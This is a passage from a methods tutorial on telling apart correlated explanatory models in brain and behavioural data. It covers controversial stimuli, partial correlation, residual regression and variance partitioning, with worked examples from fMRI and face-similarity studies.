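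The unnamed property can also be much simpler. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (2023) notes that people can tell animals from inanimate objects better than chance even when they have only some low-level and mid-level visual features to go on. Pictures matched for brightness and outline may therefore still contain other visual cues to category.

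Varying the items widely within each category reduces this risk. Bracci and Op de Beeck argue that the large shape differences among their stimuli also created large differences in other visual properties, so one of those properties is unlikely to explain the category effect. This argument is good for features that vary from one animal to another, such as brightness, but weaker for features that nearly all animals share, such as eyes. Crossing every suspected property is rarely practical, because five properties with two values each already make 32 combinations, some of which may not exist.

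### Selecting items from ratings

A researcher can also measure similarity on a continuous scale and select a set of items in which the measures are unrelated, instead of assigning items to cells. Groen and colleagues did this when they chose 30 scene categories with low correlations between their models. Martin and colleagues used another such set of 40 objects, including the hairdryer, gun and comb.

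Martin and colleagues presented the objects as written words, so the letters on the screen gave no direct information about what an object looks like. Any similarity in appearance had to come from memory. They scanned 16 people who answered questions about either visual properties, such as whether the object is angular, or conceptual ones, such as whether it is a tool. The table gives the average fit, as Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, in four brain areas:

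| Area | Question | Appearance | Feature norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral occipital cortex | Visual | 0.045 | −0.006 |
| | Conceptual | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Parahippocampal cortex | Visual | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| | Conceptual | −0.008 | 0.046 |
| Temporal pole | Visual | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| | Conceptual | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Perirhinal cortex | Visual | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| | Conceptual | 0.035 | 0.057 |

All values of 0.035 and above were significant. The temporal pole matched the meaning model whichever question people answered, whereas the lateral occipital cortex matched the appearance model only when the question was visual. The perirhinal cortex matched both models in both tasks. Because the two models are nearly uncorrelated over these words, the correlation between them cannot explain why both fit there.

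The study's results also depended on the choice of semantic measure. When Martin and colleagues replaced the feature norms with word2vec, the semantic model fitted the lateral occipital cortex significantly during the visual task (0.028). If they had used only word2vec, they could have concluded that this area represents meaning. The feature norms gave no such result, so the fit more likely comes from the visual information in word2vec.

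This approach takes a lot of work, because people must rate every new set of words. The effects in Martin and colleagues' study were also small, and small effects are harder to detect with only 40 items. Properties that are independent within the chosen set may also be correlated elsewhere. A set that favours pairs like the hairdryer and the gun contains fewer pairs like the horse and the donkey, which are similar in both appearance and meaning. The results may therefore not show how much each property contributes when people encounter objects in their usual proportions. Using words removes the pictures' visual confounds but introduces spelling, sound and word frequency as possible third properties.

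### Generating stimuli that divide the models

If the rivals are models that can process any image, a computer can search for images on which they disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposes adjusting an image until two recognition models give incompatible answers, such as "cat" and "car". A person's answer cannot agree with both, so it counts against at least one model. The researcher does not need to know the correct answer, because the models are compared with what people report.

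The same idea works for distances. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied it to faces, with 90 people divided equally among random, systematic and controversial stimulus sets. Guo, Schütt and colleagues used it with 864 people and six networks in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026). The networks had the same architecture but differed in their training task and images.

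To find useful faces, Guo and colleagues treated each network in turn as if it were the human observer. They measured how well a second copy of that network, trained from a different random start, predicted its distances, and how well the best rival did. They then adjusted the faces to increase the average of the score

u = −exp[−10(r<sub>same</sub> − r<sub>rival</sub>)],

where r<sub>same</sub> is the correlation for the second copy and r<sub>rival</sub> the correlation for the best rival. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is −0.37. Lowering the rival's correlation to 0.3 raises the score to −0.002. If the rival does better than the second copy by 0.1, the score is −2.7, so the procedure puts most weight on cases in which the wrong network would win.

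The procedure includes the correlation for the second copy because a procedure that only made the networks disagree might select faces to which each network responds erratically. Two copies of the same network would then disagree too, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the effects of training.

Participants ranked face pairs by how different they looked. With random computer-generated faces seen from the front, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between any two networks in how well they matched these rankings. With controversial faces of the same kind, optimised to make the networks disagree, four networks did significantly better than the other two. One network was trained to recover the physical properties of a face, such as its shape and lighting, and another was trained to compress and reconstruct the image. When the heads were turned to different angles,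 the gap between these two grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale. The ranking of the networks changed little between random and controversial faces of the same kind, so the optimisation mainly made existing differences easier to detect.

The ranking changed with the kind of face. For faces with varied head angles, the best networks were the one that recovered physical properties and one that had learned to reconstruct photographs. For photorealistic faces, the best was a network trained to identify people in photographs, and it beat the other five even on random faces. The best model for one kind of stimulus may therefore not be the best for another, even when the stimuli separate the models clearly.

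Optimised stimuli can also become unnatural. Guo and colleagues constrained the procedure to keep the images face-like and discarded sets with visible flaws. But controversial faces are still unusual by design, so how much models differ on them does not indicate how much they differ on ordinary faces.

The procedure also cannot separate the candidates from a model that nobody included. All six networks fell short of the noise ceiling, so none fully explains how people judge faces. The gap was wider for controversial frontal faces than for random ones. Each candidate was also a whole network containing a mixture of features. Their ranking is evidence about which kinds of training lead to human-like judgements, but identifying the facial properties behind those judgements would require a model matrix for each property.

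## Removing a confound with partial correlation or residuals

Careful selection of stimuli lowers the correlation between rival models but seldom brings it to zero, and researchers who reuse existing recordings cannot choose the stimuli at all. Partial correlation is the usual way to control for the remaining overlap during analysis. It removes from each of two matrices the part that a third matrix predicts linearly, then correlates the residuals.

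### What the formula removes

Let A stand for the distances in the activity, S for those in a semantic model and L for those in a low-level model. The partial correlation between A and S, controlling for L, is

r(A,S | L) = [r(A,S) − r(A,L) · r(S,L)] / √[(1 − r(A,L)²)(1 − r(S,L)²)].

Suppose the activity correlates at 0.50 with the semantic model and at 0.40 with the low-level model, and the two models correlate at 0.60. Then

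r(A,S | L) = (0.50 − 0.40 × 0.60) / √(0.84 × 0.64) = 0.26 / 0.73 = 0.35.

Controlling for the semantic model instead gives the low-level model

r(A,L | S) = (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.10 / 0.69 = 0.14.

The first calculation removes what low-level distance predicts about the other two distances. With all three lists of distances scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best straight-line prediction of a pair's activity distance is 0.40 times its low-level distance, and the best prediction of its semantic distance is 0.60 times its low-level distance. Subtracting these predictions leaves two lists of residuals, which correlate at 0.35. If the low-level property were the only connection between activity and meaning, we would expect them to correlate at 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. They actually correlate at 0.50, so the semantic model fits much better than the confound alone can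 explain. If only meaning mattered, the low-level model should fit at 0.30, but it fits at 0.40. Each model therefore adds something to the other, and the semantic model adds more.

The square of 0.35 is about 13 per cent, which is the semantic model's share of the variance that the low-level model left unexplained. The semantic model's unique variance, its share of all the variance in the activity distances, is 10.6 per cent.

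Some researchers subtract the confound from only one of the two lists. In this example, subtracting it from only the activity gives a correlation of 0.28, and subtracting it from only the semantic model gives 0.325. Both calculations have 0.26 in the numerator, as does the one that subtracts the confound from both lists, so a link remains in all three or in none. Their sizes differ, though, so correlations from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

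In the earlier example of the dog, cat, car and bicycle, controlling for brightness reduces the category model's correlation from 0.93 to 0.34, while controlling for category reduces the brightness model's only from 0.99 to 0.91. The 0.34 is fragile because it rests on six pairs and is sensitive to rounding. Rounding the correlations to two decimals before applying the formula gives 0.18 instead, because the formula divides one tiny number by another. When a model and its confound correlate above 0.9, a small error in a raw correlation can become a large one in the partial correlation.

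### Ranks or straight lines

Researchers can apply the formula to the distances themselves, using Pearson correlations, or to their ranks, using Spearman correlations. The choice matters because the subtraction assumes that the confound acts along a straight line. Suppose a system registers only a low-level property, but its distances grow with the square of the low-level distance. Take five pairs of stimuli, of which only the pair with the largest low-level distance crosses a category boundary:

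| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity distance | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Category distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activity after linear control | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Category after linear control | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two rows correlate at 0.85, higher than the raw correlation of 0.81 between activity and category. A researcher would conclude that the system represents category, although it has no information about category beyond the low-level property.

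Ranking the distances solves this problem. The activity and low-level distances have the same order, so the low-level ranks predict the activity ranks perfectly and leave nothing for category to explain. This works when activity distance always increases with low-level distance, but not when it first falls and then rises.

There is also an argument for keeping the original distances. If a system encodes meaning in some units and a low-level property in others, Pythagoras' theorem says that the squared straight-line distances add up:

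d² = d<sub>S</sub>² + d<sub>L</sub>².

A linear control on squared distances is then exactly right. If the distances are ranked first, the control is no longer exact, because the ranks of a sum are not the sum of the ranks. Researchers seldom know which case applies, so it makes sense to run both the linear and the rank-based control, and to plot the activity against the confound if the results differ.

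Neither version helps if the control matrix describes the confound in the wrong form. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences and used partial Spearman correlations to control for the difference in length between the sentences in each pair. Most brain areas still had a grid-like pattern in their matrices, because pairs of long sentences had consistently similar activity. A matrix of length differences cannot capture this, because a pair of 30-character sentences and a pair of 90-character sentences both get a distance of 0.

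Fodor and colleagues therefore added a second matrix containing the length of the shorter sentence in each pair. The structure they had designed into the sentences then became visible, most clearly in the language areas. Their main conclusions stayed the same, but they found the problem by looking at the matrices, and the partial correlations alone would not have revealed it.

They also used the average geometry of the participants' own visual cortex as the confound, which requires no theory of visual similarity. This should capture almost any kind of visual effect, but it may also remove too much, since visual cortex receives signals from areas later in the processing pathway.

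### What word meanings are made of

A long dispute about word meaning shows the difference partial correlation can make. The experiential view holds that the brain represents a word through the sights, sounds, actions and feelings that go with it. The taxonomic view gives the main role to categories such as "animal" and "tool", while the distributional view emphasizes which other words a word tends to appear with. The three are hard to separate because members of a category tend to share experiential features and appear in similar sentences.

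Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues applied partial correlations to this problem in a 2022 fMRI study. Their experiential model, Exp48, consists of people's ratings of how important each of 48 aspects of experience is to a word's meaning. These aspects include colour, sound pitch and manipulability. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023) summarises the results for two large sets of nouns: Exp48 accounted for all the variance explained by either of two distributional models, word2vec and GloVe, plus a further 17 per cent of the explainable variance.

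Tong, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *A Distributed Network for Multimodal Experiential Representation of Concepts*, used a dataset from an earlier report by the same group. Twenty-two people read 320 nouns, half naming objects and half naming events, six times each over three sessions. They rated how often they encountered each thing in daily life, a task meant to make them think about meaning without stressing any one feature. Tong and colleagues compared brain activity with a related 65-feature model, using a partial Pearson correlation to control for differences in word length. The model matched activity in much of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. Because word length was the only control, these matches show that the activity carries information related to experience but do not count against the taxonomic or distributional view.

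Fernandino and Conant tested all three views with reaction times instead of scans. Thirty-one people decided whether strings of letters were words. Each of 210 target nouns appeared in two sessions about a week apart, with a different noun flashed for 150 milliseconds before it each time. People tend to respond faster after a related word, so the difference between the two response times indicates which of the two earlier words was closer to the target. Each model made its own prediction,

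P = similarity(target, prime B) − similarity(target, prime A),

where a prime is the word flashed first.

Before any control, all ten models (two experiential, five distributional and three taxonomic) predicted the response times with an average correlation above 0.10. The lower estimate of the noise ceiling was only 0.147, so there was little room for one model to beat another.

No taxonomic or distributional model had a significant partial correlation after controlling for Exp48, whereas Exp48 remained significant after controlling for each of them in turn. When the best distributional and the best taxonomic model were controlled for together, the partial correlation for Exp48 was 0.043 for individual participants and 0.176 for the group average. When all eight non-experiential models were controlled for, the values were 0.039 and 0.188.

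Fernandino and Conant also tested whether Exp48 did well only because it came from human ratings. They built a control model from 12 other rated properties, such as familiarity and complexity, that do not correspond to major brain systems. It predicted the response times worse than nearly all the other models, so the use of ratings alone does not explain Exp48's advantage.

The result is good evidence that experiential similarity adds something to the other models tested, but weaker evidence that the others add nothing. The best of them had partial correlations of up to 0.021 for individual participants. These were not significant, but 0.021 is not far below 0.043 in data this noisy. None of the five distributional models was a modern language model, and Fernandino and Conant accept that a different distributional model might explain something that Exp48 does not.

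Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, repeated the comparison in the scanner. Eight healthy adults and six people with aphasia, a language disorder that in these cases followed a stroke, looked at 57 pictures and silently thought of features of each. The taxonomic model came from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. The table gives the average Spearman correlations with activity in a network of semantic areas, before and after controlling for the other three models:

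| Model | Healthy, raw | Healthy, partial | Aphasia, raw | Aphasia, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp48 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| word2vec | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| GloVe | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| WordNet | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Exp48's values barely fell, while those of the other models dropped to about zero or below. Only Exp48's values for the healthy group remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The aphasia group's results were unlikely to stay significant, because the signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.03 with six people. The researchers tested each model against zero, not against the other models, so the gap between Exp48 and word2vec is less certain than it looks in the table.

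The values for WordNet are negative because its raw correlation was close to zero, while it presumably correlates with the other models, which do fit the activity. The formula therefore subtracts more than the raw correlation. The negative values do not mean that the brain pushes members of a category apart.

WordNet may also have performed poorly partly because Swiderski and colleagues subtracted a visual model from the brain distances before computing any of these correlations. The visual model came from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, so it probably contained category information too. Because the pictures fell into six clear groups, including animals, food and musical instruments, the subtraction may have removed much of the structure that a taxonomic model could have explained.

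The answer can also depend on the words and the brain area. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* compared experiential and distributional models on words for actions and objects. For action words, both kinds of model matched activity in left frontal and temporal areas. For object words, only the experiential models matched activity in the left fusiform and angular gyri. An analysis that pools a whole network of areas and one broad set of nouns could miss a distributional contribution limited to some of those areas or nouns.

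### Subtracting the input before comparing networks

The same idea works when both matrices come from artificial networks, such as the random pair that scored 0.99 with centred kernel alignment and the trained pair that scored 0.95. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* proposes computing a similarity matrix K⁰ from the raw input and subtracting it from each network's similarity matrix K before comparing them:

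dK = K − α̂K⁰.

The coefficient α̂ makes the remainder as small as possible. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies each cell of K by the matching cell of K⁰, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared cells of K⁰. Each network has its own coefficient. After the subtraction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43).

The method assumes that

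K = αK⁰ + ε,

where ε is unrelated to the input similarity. In other words, the input's effect is linear and simply adds to whatever else the network does. This could be exactly true of a network that kept a scaled copy of its input in some units and computed something unrelated in others. Real networks transform their input, so for them it is an approximation. The researchers checked it by adding squared and higher powers of K⁰ to the regression. These barely improved the prediction, apart from a slight gain in the deeper layers of the 20-layer network they examined. The check covers only curved effects of the same pixel-based similarity. It would not detect a confound that pixel values measure badly, such as texture, and the subtraction need not remove similarity that comes from symmetries in the stimulus set.

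The researchers tested the correction by comparing 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and checking whether each pair scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all the trained pairs passed this test with the corrected measure, compared with either none or 28 per cent with the original measure, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, almost none passed with either measure.

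That failure may reflect a real difference between the networks' later layers, since the two collections contain different classes of pictures. Alternatively, the input's effect may no longer be a separate additive part by that depth. Subtracting the previous layer's matrix, rather than the input matrix, improved detection in the deeper blocks, but it also discards whatever the earlier layers had computed.

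The benefit of removing the confound varies widely between tests. In one, a language model was fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, to test whether it stayed more similar to the original model when the language was more similar to English. The rank correlation between the two similarities rose from −0.36 to 0.92 after the correction, though this test covered only four languages. In another test, of whether similar networks are similarly accurate on corrupted images, the correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

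### Removing features before fitting an encoding model

The residual method makes the subtraction on the features themselves instead of on distances. Let X₁ contain the semantic features of each moment in a story and X₂ its low-level features. A first regression predicts X₁ from X₂, and the researcher keeps what it fails to predict:

X₁′ = X₁ − f̂(X₂).

A second regression then predicts each voxel's activity from X₁′. If the first regression removed everything X₂ predicts linearly, any success must come from semantic information that the low-level features lack.

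*Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) applies the method to BERT, an early language model whose internal activity predicts brain activity during language comprehension. Removing any one of several linguistic properties from BERT's activity made its predictions significantly worse. The predictions were still much more accurate than a random vector's, so no single property accounted for BERT's success.

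The researcher could instead remove the confound from the brain recordings. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) argues against this because recordings are noisier than model features, which makes the regression that removes the confound harder to estimate. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) removes the confound from both the features and the recordings, then predicts one set of residuals from the other, much as a partial correlation does. For ordinary regression, removing it from the features is enough in principle, because residual features X₁′ that have no linear relation to the confound X₂ cannot predict a voxel that depends linearly on X₂ alone.

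The first regression is often ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, using scans of people reading stories and 985 semantic features based on how each word relates to a list of basic English words. These features predicted activity in areas associated with meaning, but also in visual cortex, where the researchers expected no semantic contribution. If a method works, controlling for what the letters looked like on the screen should remove the prediction in visual cortex.

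They tried two visual controls. The first counted the letters on the screen at each moment, using 26 features. With every method, this control worked, and semantic features then explained little of the activity in visual cortex. The second was motion energy, which describes the visual movement of the letters with 4,028 features. With ridge residuals, semantic features still predicted activity in visual cortex, as if motion energy could not account for the result. The prediction was weaker with residuals from ordinary regression and weakest with variance partitioning.

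An example with one low-level feature shows why the penalty causes this. Suppose the low-level feature correlates at 0.6 with a semantic feature, and both have variance 1. Ordinary regression subtracts 0.6 times the low-level feature from the semantic feature, and the residual is uncorrelated with the low-level feature. A ridge penalty might shrink the weight from 0.6 to 0.4, so 0.2 times the low-level feature stays in the residual. A voxel that responds only to the low-level feature would then correlate at 0.24 with the residual.

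The problem is usually worse with many features, because ridge regression shrinks the weights on low-variance patterns of features more than the weights on high-variance ones. A penalty that keeps 90 per cent of the weight on a pattern with a variance of 9 keeps only 20 per cent on a pattern with a variance of 0.25. Thousands of overlapping motion features contain many low-variance patterns and also need a strong penalty. This probably explains why the 26 letter counts caused no trouble.

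Dropping the penalty solves only part of the problem. When there are nearly as many features as time points, ordinary regression can predict almost anything in the training data, including parts of the semantic features unrelated to motion. Subtracting those predictions then removes real semantic information from the training data and may fail on new data. That may be why ordinary regression also did worse than variance partitioning with motion energy.

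In simulations where Schultheiß and colleagues knew the true unique contribution, both residual methods tended to underestimate it, and the ridge version made larger errors. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated it. So ridge residuals do not always overestimate a model's unique contribution. The comparison on real scans also assumes that visual cortex has no semantic signal of its own. The letter counts support that assumption, because they accounted for nearly all of the apparent semantic effect.

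Researchers can check the residuals X₁′ by trying to predict them from X₂ on data not used in the first regression. If X₂ still predicts them, part of the confound remains. Variance partitioning doesn't need this check because it keeps both sets of features in one model. Traces of motion in the semantic features then add little to the prediction, since the motion features can already explain the same activity.

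## Dividing explained variance into unique and shared parts

Partial correlation measures what one model adds after the researcher controls for another. Variance partitioning also measures how much the models explain in common. It starts with R², the share of the variance in the activity distances that a regression explains. With a semantic model S and a low-level model L, the researcher fits one regression on S, one on L and one on both, then subtracts:

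unique to S = R²(S,L) − R²(L)

unique to L = R²(S,L) − R²(S)

shared = R²(S) + R²(L) − R²(S,L).

In the earlier example, the activity correlated at 0.50 with the semantic model and at 0.40 with the low-level model, and the two models correlated at 0.60. The parts are:

| | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both models together | (0.25 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.36) | 0.266 |
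| Unique to the semantic model | 0.266 − 0.160 | 0.106 |
| Unique to the low-level model | 0.266 − 0.250 | 0.016 |
| Shared | 0.250 + 0.160 − 0.266 | 0.144 |

Over half of the explained variance cannot be attributed specifically to meaning or to the low-level property. Either could have produced all of the shared 14.4 per cent, or both could have contributed, and the calculation gives the same result in each case.

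The unique semantic part is the square of 0.325, the correlation that remained after subtracting the confound from only the semantic model. Nalborczyk explains this link between the two methods in *Making sense of commonality analysis*. Some papers report the square roots of the parts instead. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025) does so to make them comparable with correlation coefficients. In the example, the square roots are 0.325, 0.125 and 0.380, which do not add up to the square root of the total (0.515). They also make the semantic part look less than three times as large as the low-level part, when it is nearly seven times as large.

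### Three models and seven regressions

A third model makes the arithmetic longer. Suppose a shape model P fits the activity at 0.45 and correlates at 0.50 with each of the other two. The researcher now fits seven regressions: three with one model, three with two, and one with all three. Each kind of part has its own formula:

unique to S = R²(S,L,P) − R²(L,P)

shared by S and L only = R²(S,P) + R²(L,P) − R²(P) − R²(S,L,P)

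shared by all three = R²(S) + R²(L) + R²(P) − R²(S,L) − R²(S,P) − R²(L,P) + R²(S,L,P).

| Part | Per cent of variance |
|---|---|
| Semantic only | 6.4 |
| Low-level only | 0.4 |
| Shape only | 4.1 |
| Semantic and low-level | 3.7 |
| Semantic and shape | 4.2 |
| Low-level and shape | 1.2 |
| All three | 10.7 |
| **Total** | **30.7** |

Adding the shape model raises the total explained variance from 26.6 to 30.7 per cent. It also reduces the semantic model's unique part from 10.6 to 6.4 per cent, even though the activity has not changed.

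Partitioning variance among k models gives 2ᵏ − 1 parts, so five models give 31. In a practical guide, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Variance Partitioning*, Tarhan advises against using the method for more than three variables. Researchers with more models can treat several related ones as one group, as Dwivedi and colleagues did, or calculate only the unique parts.

### How much a correct model can claim

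Even with perfect data, the correct model may receive little unique variance. Suppose the activity distances are an exact copy of the low-level matrix, and the semantic matrix correlates with that matrix at r. The low-level model then explains everything, so R²(L) and R²(S,L) are both 1, while R²(S) is r². This gives

unique to L = 1 − r², unique to S = 0, shared = r².

| Correlation between the models | Unique to the correct model | Shared with the wrong one |
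|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 81% |

When the two models correlate at r = 0.9, the correct one uniquely explains only 19 per cent of the variance in a geometry that it explains completely. Noise shrinks this unique part further. If the low-level model correlates at 0.4 with noisy distances and the semantic model adds nothing, the low-level model's unique part is 0.4² × (1 − r²). At r = 0.9, that is 3 per cent of the variance, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with few stimuli.

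With several rivals, r² becomes R², the share of variance in the correct model's matrix that all the rivals together predict. Statisticians often report this overlap as the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²). A factor of 5 therefore means that the correct model can uniquely explain at most 20 per cent of the variance.

Properties that are only weakly correlated can still have strongly correlated similarity matrices. *Cross-species digital xenocortication model delineates molecular correlates of human brain connectome* (2026) used five matrices of similarity in gene expression to predict connections between brain regions. The gene-level measures correlated at 0.26 at most, but the matrices correlated at 0.68 to 0.84 over 2,628 pairs of regions. The five unique parts together made up only 40.7 per cent of the explained variance. Even if one of two matrices that correlate at 0.84 were the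 whole explanation, only 29 per cent of the explained variance would be unique to it.

Making correlated features uncorrelated does not reliably solve the problem either. Principal component analysis can do this, but each component may mix features from several hypotheses, so its variance can't be assigned to any one of them. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) simulated how well regression and RSA pick out the correct model, and found that decorrelating the features this way did not always solve the problem.

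### Scenes chosen to keep the models apart

Groen and colleagues reduced the overlap between their three models before scanning anyone. They drew 10,000 sets of 30 scene categories from a large database, noted the lowest correlations between the model matrices, and kept drawing until they found a set with lower ones. At the final correlations of 0.23 to 0.26, if one model fully explained the data, about 90 per cent of the variance it explained would be unique to it rather than shared with the other two models.

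The function model used people's labels for the actions possible in each scene, the object model used labels for the objects in it, and the network model used features from an image classifier. Twenty people looked at the photographs in a scanner while doing an unrelated task with a small cross at the centre of the screen. On another day, they arranged 120 of the photographs on a computer screen by similarity, using whatever criteria they liked.

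The three models together explained 50.3 per cent of the variance in the average arrangement. Groen and colleagues give the parts as percentages of that explained variance, so multiplying by 0.503 converts them to percentages of the total:

| Part | Of explained variance | Of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 37.6% | 18.9% |
| Network features only | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| Objects only | 1.4% | 0.7% |
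| Exactly two models | 23.6% | 11.9% |
| All three models | 8.4% | 4.2% |

A reader who took 37.6 per cent as a share of the total would credit the function model with twice what it explains.

A model's unique share of the explained variance also depends partly on the stimuli. Michelle Greene and colleagues had earlier collected similarity judgements for 311 scene categories, and in that full set the network features' unique share was 7.1 per cent. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed the same judgements for only their 30 categories, it rose to 28.0 per cent, while the function model's share hardly changed (45.2 and 42.8 per cent).

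The brain data gave a different picture from the arrangements. The table shows unique shares of the explained variance in the three scene areas:

| Area | Network features | Functions | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parahippocampal place area | 71.1% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Occipital place area | 68.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Medial place area | 38.7% | 41.5% | 3.2% |

In the first two areas, the function model explained almost nothing beyond the network features, although it explained the most unique variance in people's judgements. In the medial place area, functions had the largest share of the explained variance, at 41.5 per cent, but the three models together explained far less variance there than in the other areas, and none of them correlated significantly with its activity. If the models together explained 1 per cent of the total variance, for example, a 41.5 per cent share would be about 0.4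 per cent of the total.

The measurements in the medial place area were also unstable. Half the participants had seen one set of photographs and half another. The average matrices of the two halves correlated at only 0.06 in this area, compared with 0.26 in the parahippocampal place area and 0.23 in the occipital place area. Groen and colleagues rightly call the result for the medial place area inconclusive.

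They also used the shared parts as evidence. Brain activity in the scene areas correlated with the arrangements, so to find out what the two had in common, they entered the arrangement matrix as a predictor of brain activity alongside the network and function models. In the parahippocampal place area, 25.7 per cent of the explained variance was common to the arrangements and network features only, 10.1 per cent to all three predictors, and less than 1 per cent to the arrangements and functions only. So the network features capture most of the information that this area shares with people's judgements. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* applies similar reasoning to the variance that reaction times share with brain activity, and finds that intermediate network layers explain it best.

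The function effect may have been missing because participants paid little attention to the scenes in the scanner. In a second experiment, eight people silently named each scene. The network model's correlations rose in the first two areas, but the other models still added very little unique variance.

*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks* (2025) examined only ways of moving through a place, such as walking, swimming or climbing, and found that visual cortex represents them. Groen and colleagues' labels covered a much wider range of actions, and a matrix built from all of them may hide an effect that only a few produce. Their result therefore does not show that visual cortex ignores what people can do in a scene.

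### Three models that explain the same thing

Lescroart and colleagues studied the same three areas with less carefully separated models. They fitted their Fourier, distance and object models to responses to 1,260 photographs and predicted responses to another 126. Their joint model included all 33 features: nine for Fourier power, five for distance and 19 for objects.

The method gave sensible results in two areas whose preferences are well known. Only the Fourier model explained unique variance in V1, and only the object model did in the fusiform face area. In the scene areas, the three models shared most of the variance they explained, and only the object model explained any unique variance.

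Lescroart and colleagues had good reason not to treat this result as favoring object categories. The object model's predictions were not consistently better across the four participants. Earlier experiments by other researchers had also found that the parahippocampal place area responds more strongly to horizontal and vertical detail than to oblique detail, even in simple shapes without a scene, so the Fourier model should have explained some unique variance. Either that effect does not carry over to natural photographs, or the partition counted a real Fourier contribution as shared.

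The amount of shared variance is surprising because features from different models correlated at only 0.11 on average. Lescroart and colleagues explain it with a simulation. They created artificial voxels from the real features, once with partly random weights and once with the weights they had estimated from brain data. Each model explained unique variance in the voxels with partly random weights, but most of the explained variance was shared in the voxels with estimated weights.

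The difference depends on which features the voxels respond to. Distant scenes often contain sky and have a thin horizon, which adds fine horizontal detail. The scene areas respond strongly to all these features, so the three models make similar predictions there. If the voxels had responded mainly to features that are unrelated across the models, the same photographs would have separated the models. A low average correlation between features therefore does not guarantee that the models can be separated in a particular brain area.

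Object labels were the only model that explained unique variance in Lescroart and colleagues' study, but they explained little in Groen and colleagues'. The studies used different photographs and methods, but much of the discrepancy may come from the models the labels were compared with. Lescroart and colleagues compared them with Fourier power and distance, which carry little information about which objects are present. Groen and colleagues' late network layer probably contained much of that information, leaving the labels little to add.

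### Suppression and negative shared variance

Shared variance can also be negative. *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram* (Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen, 2025) gives an example with arrows on a plane, where the squared cosine of the angle between two arrows is the proportion of variance that one explains in the other. The data Y point along (1, 0). The predictor X₁ points along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to Y, and explains half its variance. The predictor X₂ points along (0, 1), at right angles to Y, and explains none. Together they explain all of it, because Y = X₁ − X₂. Shared variance is the sum of what the predictors explain separately minus what they explain together, which here is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

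Together, they explain everything, because subtracting (0, 1) from (1, 1) leaves (1, 0). The equations therefore give

unique to X₁ = 1 − 0 = 1

unique to X₂ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

shared = 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

X₂ has no relation to Y. Its unique part is 50 per cent only because it cancels the part of X₁ that is irrelevant to Y. In this effect, called suppression, two predictors together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone.

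The same thing can happen with model matrices. Let Y be the geometry of a brain area that tracks only meaning, X₂ a model of appearance, and X₁ a text embedding that mixes meaning and appearance equally. The appearance model would then have a large unique part, and a researcher could report that the area represents appearance, although the area's activity contains no information about appearance.

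Changing one number in the running example gives a milder case. If the low-level model's correlation with the activity is 0.10 instead of 0.40, the model explains 1 per cent of the variance alone, but its unique part is 6.3 per cent and the shared part is −5.3 per cent. A unique part larger than the variance the model explains alone is a sure sign of suppression, so papers should report both numbers.

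When all three correlations are positive, the shared part is negative if

r(S,L) > 2 · r(A,S) · r(A,L) / [r(A,S)² + r(A,L)²].

Suppression is mainly a risk when one model fits much better than the other. With fits of 0.50 and 0.40, the models would have to correlate above 0.98 for it to occur, but with fits of 0.50 and 0.10, a correlation above 0.38 is enough. If the two sides of the formula are equal, the shared part is exactly zero. Xiang and colleagues give an example with two predictors that correlate at 0.82, so finding no shared variance is not evidence that two models are unrelated.

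According to Xiang and colleagues, suppression occurs for half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. It should be less common in practice, because that figure includes many combinations with negative correlations, while rival models usually correlate positively with each other and with the activity.

### Non-negative weights

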